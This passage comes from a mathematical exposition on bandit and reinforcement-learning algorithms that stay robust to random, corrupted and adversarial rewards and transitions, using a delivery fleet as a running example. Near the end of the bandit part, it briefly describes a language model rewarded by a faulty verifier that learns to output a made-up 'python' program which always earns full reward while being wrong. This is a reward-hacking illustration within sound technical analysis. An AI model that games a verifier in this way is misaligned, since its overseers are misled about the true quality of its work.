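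Now suppose the losses are random and the main road is better. Let $N=\sum_t p_t$ be the expected number of trips on the back road. The regret is then exactly $\Delta N$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bound above is at most $16\sqrt{N(1+\ln T)}$, so

$$\Delta N\le16\sqrt{N(1+\ln T)},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta N\le\frac{256\,(1+\ln T)}{\Delta}.$$

The left side of the first inequality grows in proportion to the number of bad trips, while the right side grows only with the square root of that number, so the number of bad trips cannot become large. Zimmert and Seldin call this the *self-bounding* property. The algorithm does not need to test whether the losses are random, because the same inequality covers both cases.

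Lee and Orabona give up tight constants for a simpler proof. For the fleet, their bounds are about 38,000 for random losses and 32,000 for adversarial ones, so the bound is no better for random losses at this scale. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) has the same constants. Zimmert and Seldin's original theorem gives about 750 for random losses and 5,660 for adversarial ones, with all constants included.

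Their experiments support the theory. On ordinary random losses, Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far, performed best. A version of Tsallis-INF with less noisy loss estimates was a close second, ahead of UCB1 and the other algorithms.

The ranking changed when the losses on all arms rose and fell together, as they might when traffic gets worse across a whole city. One arm was always better by the same gap, but its average loss alternated between 0 and $1-\Delta$, staying at each value for longer and longer periods. UCB1 and Thompson sampling then had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF was nearly unaffected. Plain averages can mislead here because a road tried mostly in light traffic can look better than a faster road tried mostly in heavy traffic. An algorithm designed for random rewards can therefore fail even if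 there is no opponent and the best action never changes.

### Mostly random rewards with some corruption

Real data often lie between the random and adversarial extremes. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of click fraud, where bots repeatedly call up a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, so that it looks unpopular. They also mention a restaurant that is temporarily less pleasant because of construction next door.

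In their model, each round starts with an ordinary random reward for every arm. An adversary sees these rewards and the learner's probabilities, but not which arm the learner will draw, and may then change the rewards. The total corruption is

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^T\max_a\,\lvert r_t(a)-r_t^{\text{random}}(a)\rvert,$$

where $r_t(a)$ is the reward after the change.

A small $C$ is enough to ruin algorithms that permanently discard options early. Suppose an algorithm tries the roads in turn and drops whichever looks clearly worse. Ignoring constants, it needs about 1,380 trips on each road to detect a gap of 0.1. If an adversary turns 276 punctual trips on the main road into late ones during this period, that road appears 0.1 worse instead of 0.1 better. The algorithm drops it and loses nearly 100,000 over the remaining trips. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*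 (2019) also starts from this weakness and looks for guarantees that get worse only gradually as corruption increases.

Lykouris and colleagues fix the elimination algorithm by running several copies of it in parallel, some of which receive only a small share of the rounds. A copy that receives 1% of the rounds is exposed to, on average, only 1% of the corruption. It learns slowly, but corruption has little effect on it, and it can remove arms from the faster copies. The regret grows in proportion to $C$, and the algorithm does not need $C$ as an input.

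Tsallis-INF already tolerates corruption without any change. Its regret is of order

$$\frac{\ln T}{\Delta}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln T}{\Delta}}$$

for two arms. With all the constants included, Zimmert and Seldin's theorem gives the fleet these guarantees:

| Total corruption $C$ | Largest possible average regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 750 |
| 276 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 5,660 |

The last figure is the fully adversarial guarantee, which applies no matter how much the adversary changes. The 276 false reports that made the elimination algorithm lose nearly 100,000 therefore raise Tsallis-INF's guarantee by only about 550.

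Lykouris and colleagues also prove a lower bound that seems to conflict with Zimmert and Seldin's square root. If an algorithm has logarithmic regret on random rewards, some corrupted problem with $C$ of order $T^\varepsilon$ gives it regret of that same order with constant probability. Both results can be true because Zimmert and Seldin bound an average, in which gains in some runs may cancel large losses in others.

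### What no algorithm can have at once

Auer and Chiang show how much depends on this averaging. Let $x_i(t)$ be the reward of arm $i$ in round $t$ and $I_t$ the arm the learner chose. There are two ways to average the regret:

$$\text{pseudo-regret}=\max_i\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t x_i(t)-x_{I_t}(t)\Big],\qquad \text{expected regret}=\mathbb E\Big[\max_i\sum_t x_i(t)-x_{I_t}(t)\Big].$$

Pseudo-regret compares the learner with the arm that is best on average over all possible runs, while expected regret compares it with the arm that turns out best in each run. If each road had a 50% chance of being punctual on every trip, any way of choosing between them would have zero pseudo-regret. But over a million trips, one road would be punctual more often by chance, and the expected regret would be about 280.

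Auer and Chiang prove that one algorithm can have pseudo-regret of order $\ln T$ on random rewards and nearly $\sqrt T$ on adversarial ones. They also prove that if an algorithm's pseudo-regret on random rewards grows more slowly than $(\ln T)^2$, some adversary who reacts to its choices can make its expected regret almost linear in $T$.

The proof relies on such an algorithm exploring rarely. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and arm 2 gives 3/8 on average. Auer and Chiang divide the run into phases, each three times as long as the one before. The number of phases is proportional to $\ln T$, so if the algorithm tries arm 2 fewer than about $(\ln T)^2$ times in all, some phase contains fewer than about $\ln T$ of those tries. The adversary raises arm 2's average to 5/8 at the start of that phase. With so few tries, there is a small but significant chance that the algorithm sees nothing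 unusual and stays with arm 1. It then loses 1/8 per round for the whole phase, which is longer than all earlier phases combined.

A learner that notices the change could gain from it by playing the better arm both before and after. These gains can offset the rare large losses on average, so pseudo-regret can stay low. An adversary who reacts to the learner can prevent this by lowering arm 2's average again as soon as the learner has tried it too often. Even an adversary who fixes everything in advance can cause almost linear regret with a small probability, which rules out a high-probability guarantee of order $\sqrt T$.

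A learner can avoid the problem by accepting regret of order $(\ln T)^2$ on random rewards, as Bubeck and Slivkins's algorithm does. Ignoring constants, this raises the fleet's figure from 138 to about 1,900. A firm that will run the system only once and cannot tolerate a very bad run may prefer to accept the higher regret.

The proof for Tsallis-INF also assumes a single best arm. If two roads are equally good, trips on either add no regret, so low regret no longer limits how often the learner uses the second one. Zimmert and Seldin suspected that the assumption was unnecessary, because adding copies of the best arm did no harm in their experiments. Zhan, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits*, credit Shinji Ito with proving logarithmic regret without the assumption in 2021. They prove, also without it, that the probability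 of choosing any worse arm falls as $1/t$.

### Low regret is not the same as finding the best arm

If the firm runs a trial and then commits to one road, it may care only about the chance of picking the wrong road at the end, not about regret during the trial. Zimmert and Seldin cite a 2018 result by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues that no algorithm can achieve the best possible rates for this task in both the random and the adversarial case.

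Zhan, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Does 1/2-Tsallis-INF Also Work Well for Best-Arm Identification?*, measured how well the unmodified algorithm identifies the best arm when rewards are random. After $t$ rounds, they pick the arm with the lowest estimated total loss. The probability of error falls roughly as $t^{-2}$ when the algorithm updates cautiously, and it cannot fall appreciably faster. Doubling the length of the trial therefore cuts the probability of error to about a quarter. If the firm instead sent half the trips down each road, doubling the trial would square the standard upper bound on that probability, $e^{-t\Delta^2/4}$.

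Improvement is slow because the algorithm rarely takes the back road. By round $t$, it takes that road with a probability of order $1/t$, so each late parcel there adds an amount of order $t$ to the estimated loss. The estimate fluctuates by as much as the difference it is supposed to measure. Splitting trips equally between the roads avoids this, but the fleet would incur a regret of 50,000 over a million trips. Which algorithm a firm should use therefore depends on whether it wants to learn while operating or choose once.

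### More actions and more extreme rewards

Trying each of thousands of possible routes separately would take too long. In a *linear bandit*, each action has a list of known features, and its average loss is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. One trip then provides information about every route that shares features with the one taken.

On random losses, the lowest possible regret is about $c^*\ln T$, where $c^*$ measures the regret incurred while gathering enough information to identify the best action. $c^*$ can be far smaller than one over the smallest gap, because trying one very informative action may show which of two others is better. Earlier single-update algorithms did not benefit from this. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) gives the first that does. For $K$ actions with $d$ features, its regret is of order $c^*\ln K\ln T$ on random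 losses and $\sqrt{dT\ln K}$ on adversarial ones.

Informative actions protect less against corruption. Zhao and Tan construct problems in which $c^*$ stays moderate while the smallest gap $\Delta$ becomes tiny. Some corruption of total size $C$ then forces every algorithm to have regret of at least order $\sqrt{C/\Delta}$, with this bound capped at $\sqrt T$. Their algorithm comes close to the bound, with a corruption term proportional to $\sqrt C\,\Delta^{-129/256}$. If there are infinitely many actions, those near the best one may be almost as good, and Zhao and Tan give an example where no algorithm can keep the extra regret from corruption to order $\sqrt C$.

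The guarantees also get weaker when rewards can be extreme. All the results so far assume rewards within known limits, but financial losses or network delays may occasionally be enormous. Zhao and colleagues assume only that the average of $|\text{loss}|^\varepsilon$ is below a known value, for some known $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 2. A smaller $\varepsilon$ allows more extreme losses. Their algorithm clips very large losses and corrects for the resulting bias. For a fixed number of arms, its regret is of order $T^{1/\varepsilon}$ in the adversarial case, which is the best possible, and still of order $\ln T$ on random losses. Over a million rounds, $T^{1/\varepsilon}$ is 1,000 at $\varepsilon=2$ and 10,000 at $\varepsilon=1.5$. Zhao and colleagues also prove the first best-of-both-worlds guarantee for linear bandits with such losses.

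### What low regret leaves out

All these guarantees compare the learner with a fixed action. Suppose parcels arrive on time by the main road only on odd-numbered trips, and by the back road only on even-numbered ones. Using either road for every trip would deliver 500,000 of the million parcels on time, so a learner that delivers 500,000 on time has no regret, even though alternating between the roads would deliver them all on time.

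The firm may also care more about doing at least as well as its existing dispatch plan than about matching the best road in hindsight. A learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ could do worse than that plan by the same order, with little possible gain if the plan was already nearly optimal. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives an algorithm that protects such a baseline by mixing it with a learner. The algorithm gives the learner more weight when the baseline does worse in the data, and restarts with less weight on the learner when the learner's estimated regret exceeds a budget. The expected loss relative to the baseline then grows only as $\ln T$. Regret against any fixed action stays near $\sqrt T$ in the adversarial case and grows as a power of $\ln T$ on random losses with a single best action.

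This works for routes made of many road segments, as long as the baseline uses every segment with positive probability. The protection slightly weakens the regret guarantee. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that an algorithm with regret of exactly order $\sqrt T$ cannot also guarantee logarithmic loss relative to every baseline.

Their adversary may know the learner's probabilities but not the outcome of the current draw, as in the corruption model. If the adversary could also know the outcome, choosing randomly would not protect the learner, as in Grand-Clément's fork example.

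For a system trained on a faulty grader, the most serious limitation is that the corruption model measures regret in the rewards the learner receives, including the changed ones. If the firm cares about the original rewards, regret measured in those can be up to $2C$ larger. With 276 false reports, this adds at most 552 to the fleet's guarantee of 1,300.

An exploitable error makes $C$ far larger. Suppose a language model can answer a question in two styles. Careful arithmetic is right 60% of the time and earns 0.6 on average, while a made-up program containing the word "python" is always wrong but always earns 1. The false reward is available in every round, so over a million rounds $C$ is at least a million, and the allowance of $2C$ exceeds everything the learner could earn. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm will settle on the made-up program and have very low regret by the verifier's rewards,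 but it will earn almost 600,000 less in true reward than careful arithmetic would have.

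## What changes when the dynamics are adversarial too?

In a longer task, unlike in a bandit, each action also affects which states and rewards the system can reach afterwards. Learning remains feasible if an adversary controls only the rewards. If it also controls the transitions, regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Regret is much lower if the adversary is confined to a few known steps.

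Let $K$ now be the number of episodes, $H$ the number of steps in each, $S$ the number of possible states at each step, and $A$ the number of actions.

### Why adversarial rewards alone are manageable

With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are $4^{200}$, or about $10^{120}$, ways to assign an action to every state at every step. No learner can try them all as if each were a separate bandit arm. But 800 numbers are enough to describe what a policy does: the probabilities $q_h(s,a)$ of being in state $s$ at step $h$ and taking action $a$ there. These make up the policy's *occupancy measure*. (*Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses a slightly finer version that also records the next state.) The policy's expected loss in episode $k$ is

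$$\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,\ell_h^k(s,a),$$

where $\ell_h^k(s,a)$ is the loss that the adversary has set for that step, state and action.

If the dynamics are fixed, a policy has the same occupancy measure in every episode, so what the learner learns about the losses in one state helps it evaluate every policy that visits that state. The attainable occupancy measures also form a fixed convex set, described by linear equations that require the probability of entering a state to equal the probability of leaving it. In each episode, the learner picks a point in this set, and its loss is linear in that point. Standard methods for this simpler problem keep regret to order $\sqrt K$.

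Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour's *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009) studied rewards that may change adversarially after every step while the dynamics stay fixed. According to *Learning in Online MDPs* (2021), their algorithm's regret grew as the square root of time, but the learner had to know the dynamics and see the losses of all actions. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019) used occupancy measures to remove both requirements.

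### How one changing transition breaks the method

Suppose the van comes to a drawbridge at step 5 of every 20-step trip, and on day $k$ the bridge's operator lets it cross with probability $\varrho_k$. The van later reaches the customer's street with probability 0.7 if it crosses and 0.2 if it has to turn back. Its overall probability of reaching the street is therefore $0.7\varrho_k+0.2(1-\varrho_k)$. This is 0.65 on a day when $\varrho_k=0.9$ and 0.25 on a day when $\varrho_k=0.1$, though the van follows the same policy on both.

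When the dynamics are adversarial too, a policy no longer has a single occupancy measure, and the set of attainable measures changes from day to day. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) point out in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* that the earlier proofs fail for this reason even if only one step is adversarial.

Averaging the dynamics over many days doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a route crosses two bridges, which are both open on half of all days and both closed on the rest. The route works on 50% of days. But in the average dynamics each bridge is open half the time, so a planner using those dynamics expects the route to work on only 25% of days. If another road works on 40% of days, the planner chooses that road and loses an average of a tenth of a delivery per day for as long as the system runs. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement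 Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) traces the linear regret of earlier algorithms to this mismatch.

Memory also becomes useful, because what a policy observes early in an episode can reveal which dynamics it faces. With fixed dynamics, no policy does better than the best *Markov* policy, which looks only at the current state and step. Wang and colleagues give an example with five episodes in which the best Markov policy has an average loss of 0.4 and the best policy with memory has an average loss of 0. Regret therefore depends on whether the comparison policy may remember earlier parts of the episode.

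### The combination lock

In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved that adversarial dynamics can make regret exponential in $H$. Their proof uses a problem that works like a combination lock. Schlisselberg and colleagues give a simple version with a good room and a bad room at each step. The correct action in a good room leads to the next good room. Any wrong action leads to a bad room, and from there every action leads to another bad room. Only the loss at the end of the episode depends on whether the learner is still in a good room. The correct actions are the same in every episode, so a fixed policy can open the lock every time.

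The adversary tosses a coin to redraw the good room at every step of every episode. After any action, right or wrong, the learner sees either room with probability 1/2, so it can't tell nineteen correct actions followed by a mistake from twenty mistakes. If the good rooms also stayed the same, the lock would be easy, because two actions and 20 steps give at most 80 transitions. The learner could map them in about 80 episodes and then find out which final room is better.

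The learner can only test whole combinations, of which there are $2^{20}$, or about a million. This is a bandit with $2^H$ arms, and the usual bandit bound gives regret of at least order

$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\,K\}.$$

Regret is therefore linear until the number of episodes is comparable to the number of combinations. Schlisselberg and colleagues raise the lower bound to $\sqrt{A^H S K}$ for problems with $A$ actions and more states, and give an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors and powers of $H$. Both results compare the learner with the best Markov policy. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal regret against the best policy with memory is of order $\sqrt{(SA)^H K}$.

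The adversary in this proof only tosses coins. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that an even weaker adversary is enough. The opponent picks one of $H$ fixed Markov policies uniformly at random in each episode, and the learner sees the opponent's actions but not which policy produced them. Regret is still at least of order $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$. The difficulty therefore comes from a hidden choice that affects many steps of the same episode, and can arise without malice. Even if a designer knows that traffic conditions follow stable odds from day to day, the same difficulty can arise if the day's conditions are hidden and link one junction to the next.

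The learner can avoid exponential regret if it gets more information. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that if the learner receives the complete dynamics after each episode, regret against Markov policies falls to order $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK\log A}$, even if it sees only the losses on its own path. For the van, this would mean a daily record of what would have happened at every junction, including those it never reached. But their algorithm keeps a weight for every policy, and there are about $10^{120}$ of them. Liu and colleagues prove that keeping regret sublinear can still be computationally hard even when the learner knows the game and the opponent draws its policy from a small known set and reveals it after each episode.

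A designer can also accept a lower target, the minimax value, which is what the best policy could guarantee against a perfect opponent. Tian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose regret relative to this value is of order $K^{2/3}$. This target protects the learner but may miss opportunities. In an example by Liu and colleagues, an opponent plays rock for the first half of a long series of rock-paper-scissors and paper for the second half. The minimax strategy of choosing at random breaks even on average, while always playing paper would win half the games and draw the rest.

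### When only a few steps are adversarial

In many systems, most of the dynamics are stable and only a few points are open to interference. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the example of one vulnerable router in a communication network. They let $\Lambda$ of the $H$ steps have adversarial transitions, while the others have fixed but unknown transition probabilities. The losses may be adversarial at every step. Their first algorithm requires the adversarial steps to be known.

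It relies on the drawbridge changing how often the van crosses but not what happens afterwards. The probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 come from ordinary traffic and the van's own policy, so they are the same every day, and only $\varrho_k$ changes. The learner keeps a separate occupancy measure for each of the two cases instead of one that mixes them.

In general, a *condition* $c$ lists what happened at each earlier adversarial step: the state, the action and the next state. The *conditioned occupancy measure* $\mu_h(s,a,c)$ is the probability of reaching state $s$ at step $h$ by way of $c$ and taking action $a$ there, assuming the adversary's transitions allow $c$. If $\varrho_k(c)$ is the probability that they do so in episode $k$, the ordinary occupancy measure is

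$$q_h^k(s,a)=\sum_c \mu_h(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c).$$

The first factor stays the same across episodes, and the adversary controls the second. The learner can therefore treat $\varrho_k(c)\,\ell_h^k(s,a)$ as a single adversarial loss and optimise over the fixed set of conditioned measures, much as it did when only the rewards were adversarial.

The learner does not need to know $\varrho_k$, because it can use importance weighting, as bandit algorithms do. The van reaches the customer's street via the bridge with probability $0.7\varrho_k$, so dividing the loss observed there by 0.7 gives an estimate whose average is $\varrho_k$ times the loss. The learner also has to estimate the 0.7. It uses the highest value that fits its data, so its loss estimates are slightly too low on average.

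The price is the number of conditions. With 10 states and 4 actions, one adversarial step has $10\times4\times10=400$ of them, and each further step multiplies the number again. If the adversarial steps are consecutive, the regret against policies with memory is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{K S^{\Lambda+2}A^{\Lambda+1}}+\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+H^3S^2A,$$

up to logarithmic factors. If they are scattered, the first term becomes $HS^{\Lambda}\sqrt{KSA^{\Lambda+1}}$. The exponent contains $\Lambda$ but not $H$.

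### One adversarial step compared with twenty

The table gives the factor that multiplies $\sqrt K$ in these bounds, and the number of episodes after which the average regret per episode falls to 1, for a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode. Each step has a loss between 0 and 1, so the total loss in an episode is at most 20. The last row uses the bound by Wang and colleagues, and all rows omit constants and logarithms.

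| Adversarial steps | Factor multiplying $\sqrt K$ | Episodes until average regret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,100 | 72 million |
| 1 | 10,500 | 120 million |
| 2, consecutive | 24,000 | 580 million |
| 2, scattered | 59,000 | 3.4 billion |
| 3, consecutive | 109,000 | 12 billion |
| 3, scattered | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| All 20 | $10^{16}$ | $10^{32}$ |

The first adversarial step raises the factor by only about 30%, because learning the ordinary dynamics already accounts for most of the factor. After that, the part of the bound due to the adversary grows about sixfold with each consecutive step and twentyfold with each scattered one.

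These guarantees are loose, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute numbers. But the last row also reflects a real difficulty, because Wang and colleagues show that for any algorithm there is a problem in which regret stays nearly linear until $K$ exceeds about $4(SA)^H\log K$. Here that is about $3.5\times10^{34}$ episodes, which would take a fleet making a billion trips a day roughly $10^{23}$ years.

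A designer who only wants to match the best Markov policy can get a smaller bound when the adversarial steps are consecutive. The second algorithm by Schlisselberg and colleagues chooses a complete plan for the adversarial block as soon as the system enters it. One episode then provides information about every plan that would have taken the same actions. This reduces the first term of the bound to $H\sqrt{KS^3A^{\Lambda+1}}$, and with three consecutive adversarial steps the overall factor drops from 109,000 to 18,000. Schlisselberg and colleagues don't have an efficient way to run this algorithm, whereas their first algorithm runs in time polynomial in $S^\Lambda$, $A^\Lambda$, $H$ and $K$.

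### If the designer cannot name the steps

Schlisselberg and colleagues also handle the case where the designer knows how many steps are adversarial but not which ones. They run a copy of the first algorithm for each possible set of adversarial steps and use Exp3, a bandit algorithm for adversarial rewards, to choose which copy controls each episode. With 20 steps, there are about 20 copies if one step is adversarial and over 1,000 if three are.

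Each copy learns only from the episodes it controls, so the procedure must sometimes pick a copy at random so that the correct one keeps getting data. This raises the regret to order $K^{2/3}$. With one unknown adversarial step, the bound guarantees an average regret of 1 only after about 4.4 billion episodes, compared with 120 million if the step is known. According to the paper, $K^{2/3}$ is probably not the best possible rate.

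A designer who has narrowed the adversarial step down to a few candidates can label them all adversarial instead of searching, because the first algorithm still works if some of the labelled steps are actually stable. Labelling two candidates requires 580 million episodes if they are consecutive and 3.4 billion if not, both fewer than the 4.4 billion for a search. With three candidates, even consecutive ones, the search has the better guarantee. The comparison is rough because the bounds omit constants, but it suggests that labelling extra steps as a precaution soon requires more episodes than searching for the adversarial one.

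### Limiting the total change instead

An alternative is to let the adversary change any transition but limit the total amount of change, as in the corruption model for bandits. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, measure this total as

$$C=\min_{P'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h}\max_{s,a}\,\big\lVert P_h^k(\cdot\mid s,a)-P'_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1 .$$

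Here $P'$ is the set of fixed dynamics that best fits the episodes. The double bars mean the sum of absolute differences in probability, so moving five percentage points of probability from one next state to another counts as 0.1. Jin and colleagues achieve regret of order $\sqrt K+C$ with adversarial losses, even if the learner does not know $C$.

This approach suits small or brief disturbances that may occur anywhere. Over a million days, $\sqrt K$ is 1,000, so a total change of 1,000 doesn't alter the order of the regret. A five-point shift at one step on 10,000 of the days would stay within that total. A storm that disrupts all 20 steps for ten days adds at most $2\times20\times10=400$, however long the system runs. The designer would have to name all 20 steps as adversarial to cover the same storm by naming steps.

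The drawbridge is the opposite case. Suppose the operator opens it on half of the days and closes it on the other half. The best fixed description is 50–50, which differs from the truth by 1 every day. $C$ therefore equals $K$ and the guarantee is linear in $K$, although 19 of the 20 steps never change. A bridge that was always closed would add nothing to $C$, because $C$ measures only variation. The algorithm by Schlisselberg and colleagues still keeps regret to order $\sqrt K$, however extreme the operator's choices are, because its regret bound does not grow with the amount of change at a named step.

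The bound by Jin and colleagues is also weaker in practice than $\sqrt K+C$ suggests. When the learner knows $C$, the $C$ term in the bound has a factor of $H|S|^4A$, where $|S|$ is the total number of states across all steps. With about 200 states, that factor is around $10^{11}$. The bound describes how regret grows with the number of episodes, but it does not guarantee a small loss in a run of realistic length.

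### Making the vulnerable part small

A designer who distrusts the dynamics gains a great deal by specifying where interference can happen. Treating all 20 steps as adversarial makes learning hopeless, but treating just one that way makes it only slightly harder. This benefit depends on the other 19 steps really having stable odds, because the guarantee doesn't cover interference at a step the designer has labelled as stable.

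A single vulnerable place can make several steps adversarial, because steps in this model are positions in the episode. If the van might reach the drawbridge at any point from step 5 to step 8, all four steps count as adversarial. By the bound for consecutive steps, the number of episodes needed then rises from 120 million to about 420 billion. A timetable that always brings the van to the bridge at step 5 would avoid this increase without making the bridge any more reliable.

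## What shape should the worst-case set for uncertain dynamics have?

A designer who cannot wait millions of episodes for a system to learn can plan from existing data instead. The planner computes the minimax policy over an uncertainty set of possible dynamics. Two sets can allow the same range for each probability and still lead to very different policies, because they differ in which values can occur together.

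### One unknown probability or two

Grand-Clément's fork, from the first section, shows how much this matters. Suppose a customer is always either at home or at the office, and the van has time to try only one address. Delivery at home succeeds with probability $p$ and delivery at the office with probability $1-p$, and the designer knows nothing about $p$. If the van goes to the home address with probability $x$, its chance of success is

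$$xp+(1-x)(1-p).$$

This is linear in $p$, so an adversary does the most harm by choosing $p=0$ or $p=1$, which leaves the van with a chance equal to the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. The van does best by tossing a coin, which guarantees a chance of 1/2.

Giving the chance for each address its own range from 0 to 1 is easier to work with, but it allows an impossible combination, as the separate reward intervals did in the two-contract example. The adversary can set both chances to 0, as if the customer were at neither address, so every policy has a worst case of 0.

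Suppose a delivery pays 10, and the van can instead leave the parcel in a locker for a guaranteed 3. With a single $p$, the van can guarantee an average of 5 by tossing a coin between the addresses, but with separate ranges it uses the locker. Data that narrows the ranges may not change this choice. If records show that $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the van is guaranteed only 2 at either address under separate ranges, so it still uses the locker, although the coin toss would guarantee 5 with a single $p$.

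### Three common shapes

Researchers call an uncertainty set *rectangular* if the adversary can choose each part of the dynamics separately. The name comes from the rectangle, which contains every combination of an x-value from one range and a y-value from another.

In an *sa-rectangular* set, the adversary chooses the dynamics separately for each state and action, as with the separate ranges for the two addresses. In an *s-rectangular* set, it chooses separately for each state, but the set may link the actions within a state, as the single $p$ does.

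An *r-rectangular* set builds all the dynamics from $r$ shared probability distributions, called *factors*:

$$P(s,a,s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i(s').$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known, and the adversary chooses each factor $w_i$ from its own set. For example, a van that breaks down might end up at any of three garages, with unknown odds that are the same wherever it broke down. Those odds form one factor, and its weight for each road is the known chance of a breakdown there.

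| Shape | The adversary chooses separately for | Can a planner compute an optimal policy efficiently? | Might the policy have to randomise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | each state and action | yes | no |
| s-rectangular | each state | yes, if the set is convex | yes |
| r-rectangular | each factor | yes, if rewards don't depend on the next state | no, under the same condition |
| General | nothing in particular | not in general | yes, and it may need memory |

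A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The "yes" answers also assume that the set for each state or factor has a simple enough form, such as all distributions within some distance of an estimate.

With an sa-rectangular set, the planner can work out each action's worst case on its own and pick the action with the best one. The optimal values satisfy

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal U_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

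When the worst case is chosen separately for each action, randomising cannot help, because the guarantee of a mixture is the average of the actions' guarantees. In an s-rectangular set, the dynamics that are worst for one action may be good for another, so a mixture can have a better guarantee than either action alone. Grand-Clément proves that the policy never has to mix more actions in a state than the number of independent unknowns there plus one, so two actions are enough when there is one unknown $p$.

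Randomising has practical drawbacks. Grand-Clément points out that it would be hard to explain to doctors why a random number generator had chosen a patient's treatment.

### Why links between states make planning hard

If the adversary chooses the dynamics separately in each state, finding the worst case for a fixed policy means solving a Markov decision process. The adversary's choices of dynamics are the actions, and its goal is to minimize total reward. The usual planning methods, which work out the best choice one state at a time, therefore still apply.

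These methods fail if one unknown affects several states. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, simplified here, the system starts in state A or B with equal probability, and only the first reward counts. In A, its best action earns $1-p$ on average. In B, it can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble worth $2p-1$ on average.

If the adversary can choose a different $p$ in each state, it picks $p=1$ in A, which leaves nothing. In B, the gamble could lose 1, so the planner takes the safe option. The guarantee is 0. If $p$ must be the same in both states, the gamble pays off exactly when A goes badly. Taking the gamble half the time earns

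$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14,$$

whatever $p$ is. But if the system were certain to start in B, the safe option would be best. As with linked rewards, the best action depends on where the system started, which a method that looks at one state at a time cannot take into account.

No set avoids the problem entirely. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that state-by-state planning works for all possible rewards only with s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets. Their proof uses a condition called *simultaneous solvability*, which requires that, whatever the values of the next states, a single member of the set is the worst one in every state. The example violates this condition because the worst value of $p$ is 1 in A and 0 in B.

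Without this condition, even checking the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases. Grand-Clément gives a proof based on round trips, which can be illustrated with a van that drives on a network of one-way streets and earns a reward only at the depot. The set requires the probabilities of entering each junction to add up to 1, just as the probabilities of leaving it do. The adversary tries to keep the van away from the depot for as long as possible. At best, it can send the van on a tour that visits every other junction once before returning, so finding the worst case would reveal whether such a tour exists, which is a famously hard problem.

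Assuming independence between states is sometimes accurate as well as convenient. If traffic at each junction varies on its own from hour to hour, a set that links the junctions would leave out cases that can happen. If a rectangular set is also convex, an adversary that picks new dynamics at every step can do no more harm than one that picks them once, so the set also protects against conditions that change between visits, as long as they stay within it.

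### Do shared factors reduce the pessimism?

Factor-based sets came out of an attempt to represent links between states while keeping planning tractable. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, give the example of a patient whose health changes from month to month. The same genetics and physiology affect the patient in every state of health, so it seems too cautious to let an adversary choose the dynamics separately in each one. With enough factors, any uncertainty set can take this form, so the form alone doesn't make planning easier. Their algorithm is fast because it also assumes that the adversary chooses each factor separately.

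They tested the idea on a model with five states of health, a state for death and three drug doses. Higher doses earned less reward because they are more invasive. They approximated the estimated dynamics with eight factors, then built one uncertainty set around the factors and a second, s-rectangular set around the dynamics of each state. Both sets limited the change in any one entry to the same amount, 0.09 in the table below. The table gives rewards as percentages of what the ordinary optimal policy earns if the estimates are right.

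| | Ordinary policy | Factor-based policy | State-based policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dynamics | 100 | 92.92 | 89.56 |
| Worst case in the factor-based set | 35.63 | 36.56 | |
| Worst case in the state-based set | 31.51 | | 38.69 |
| Average over random changes with a factor structure | | 91.26 | 87.26 |
| Average over independent random changes | | 73.77 | 64.94 |

The factor-based policy did better than the state-based policy under the estimated dynamics and under both kinds of random change. But it gave up 7 points to improve on the ordinary policy's worst case by only 0.9, while the state-based policy gave up 10 points and gained 7.2 in its own worst case. The two worst cases are not directly comparable, because they come from different sets and the factor-based set doesn't lie inside the state-based one. The random tests left out the ordinary policy, so they don't show that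 either kind of robustness helped.

In a second test, about when to repair a machine, the factor-based policy was identical to the ordinary one. The state-based policy scored 2.2 points lower under the estimated dynamics but raised the worst case from 85.46 to 86.62. Goyal and Grand-Clement suggest that robustness may have been unnecessary in this problem.

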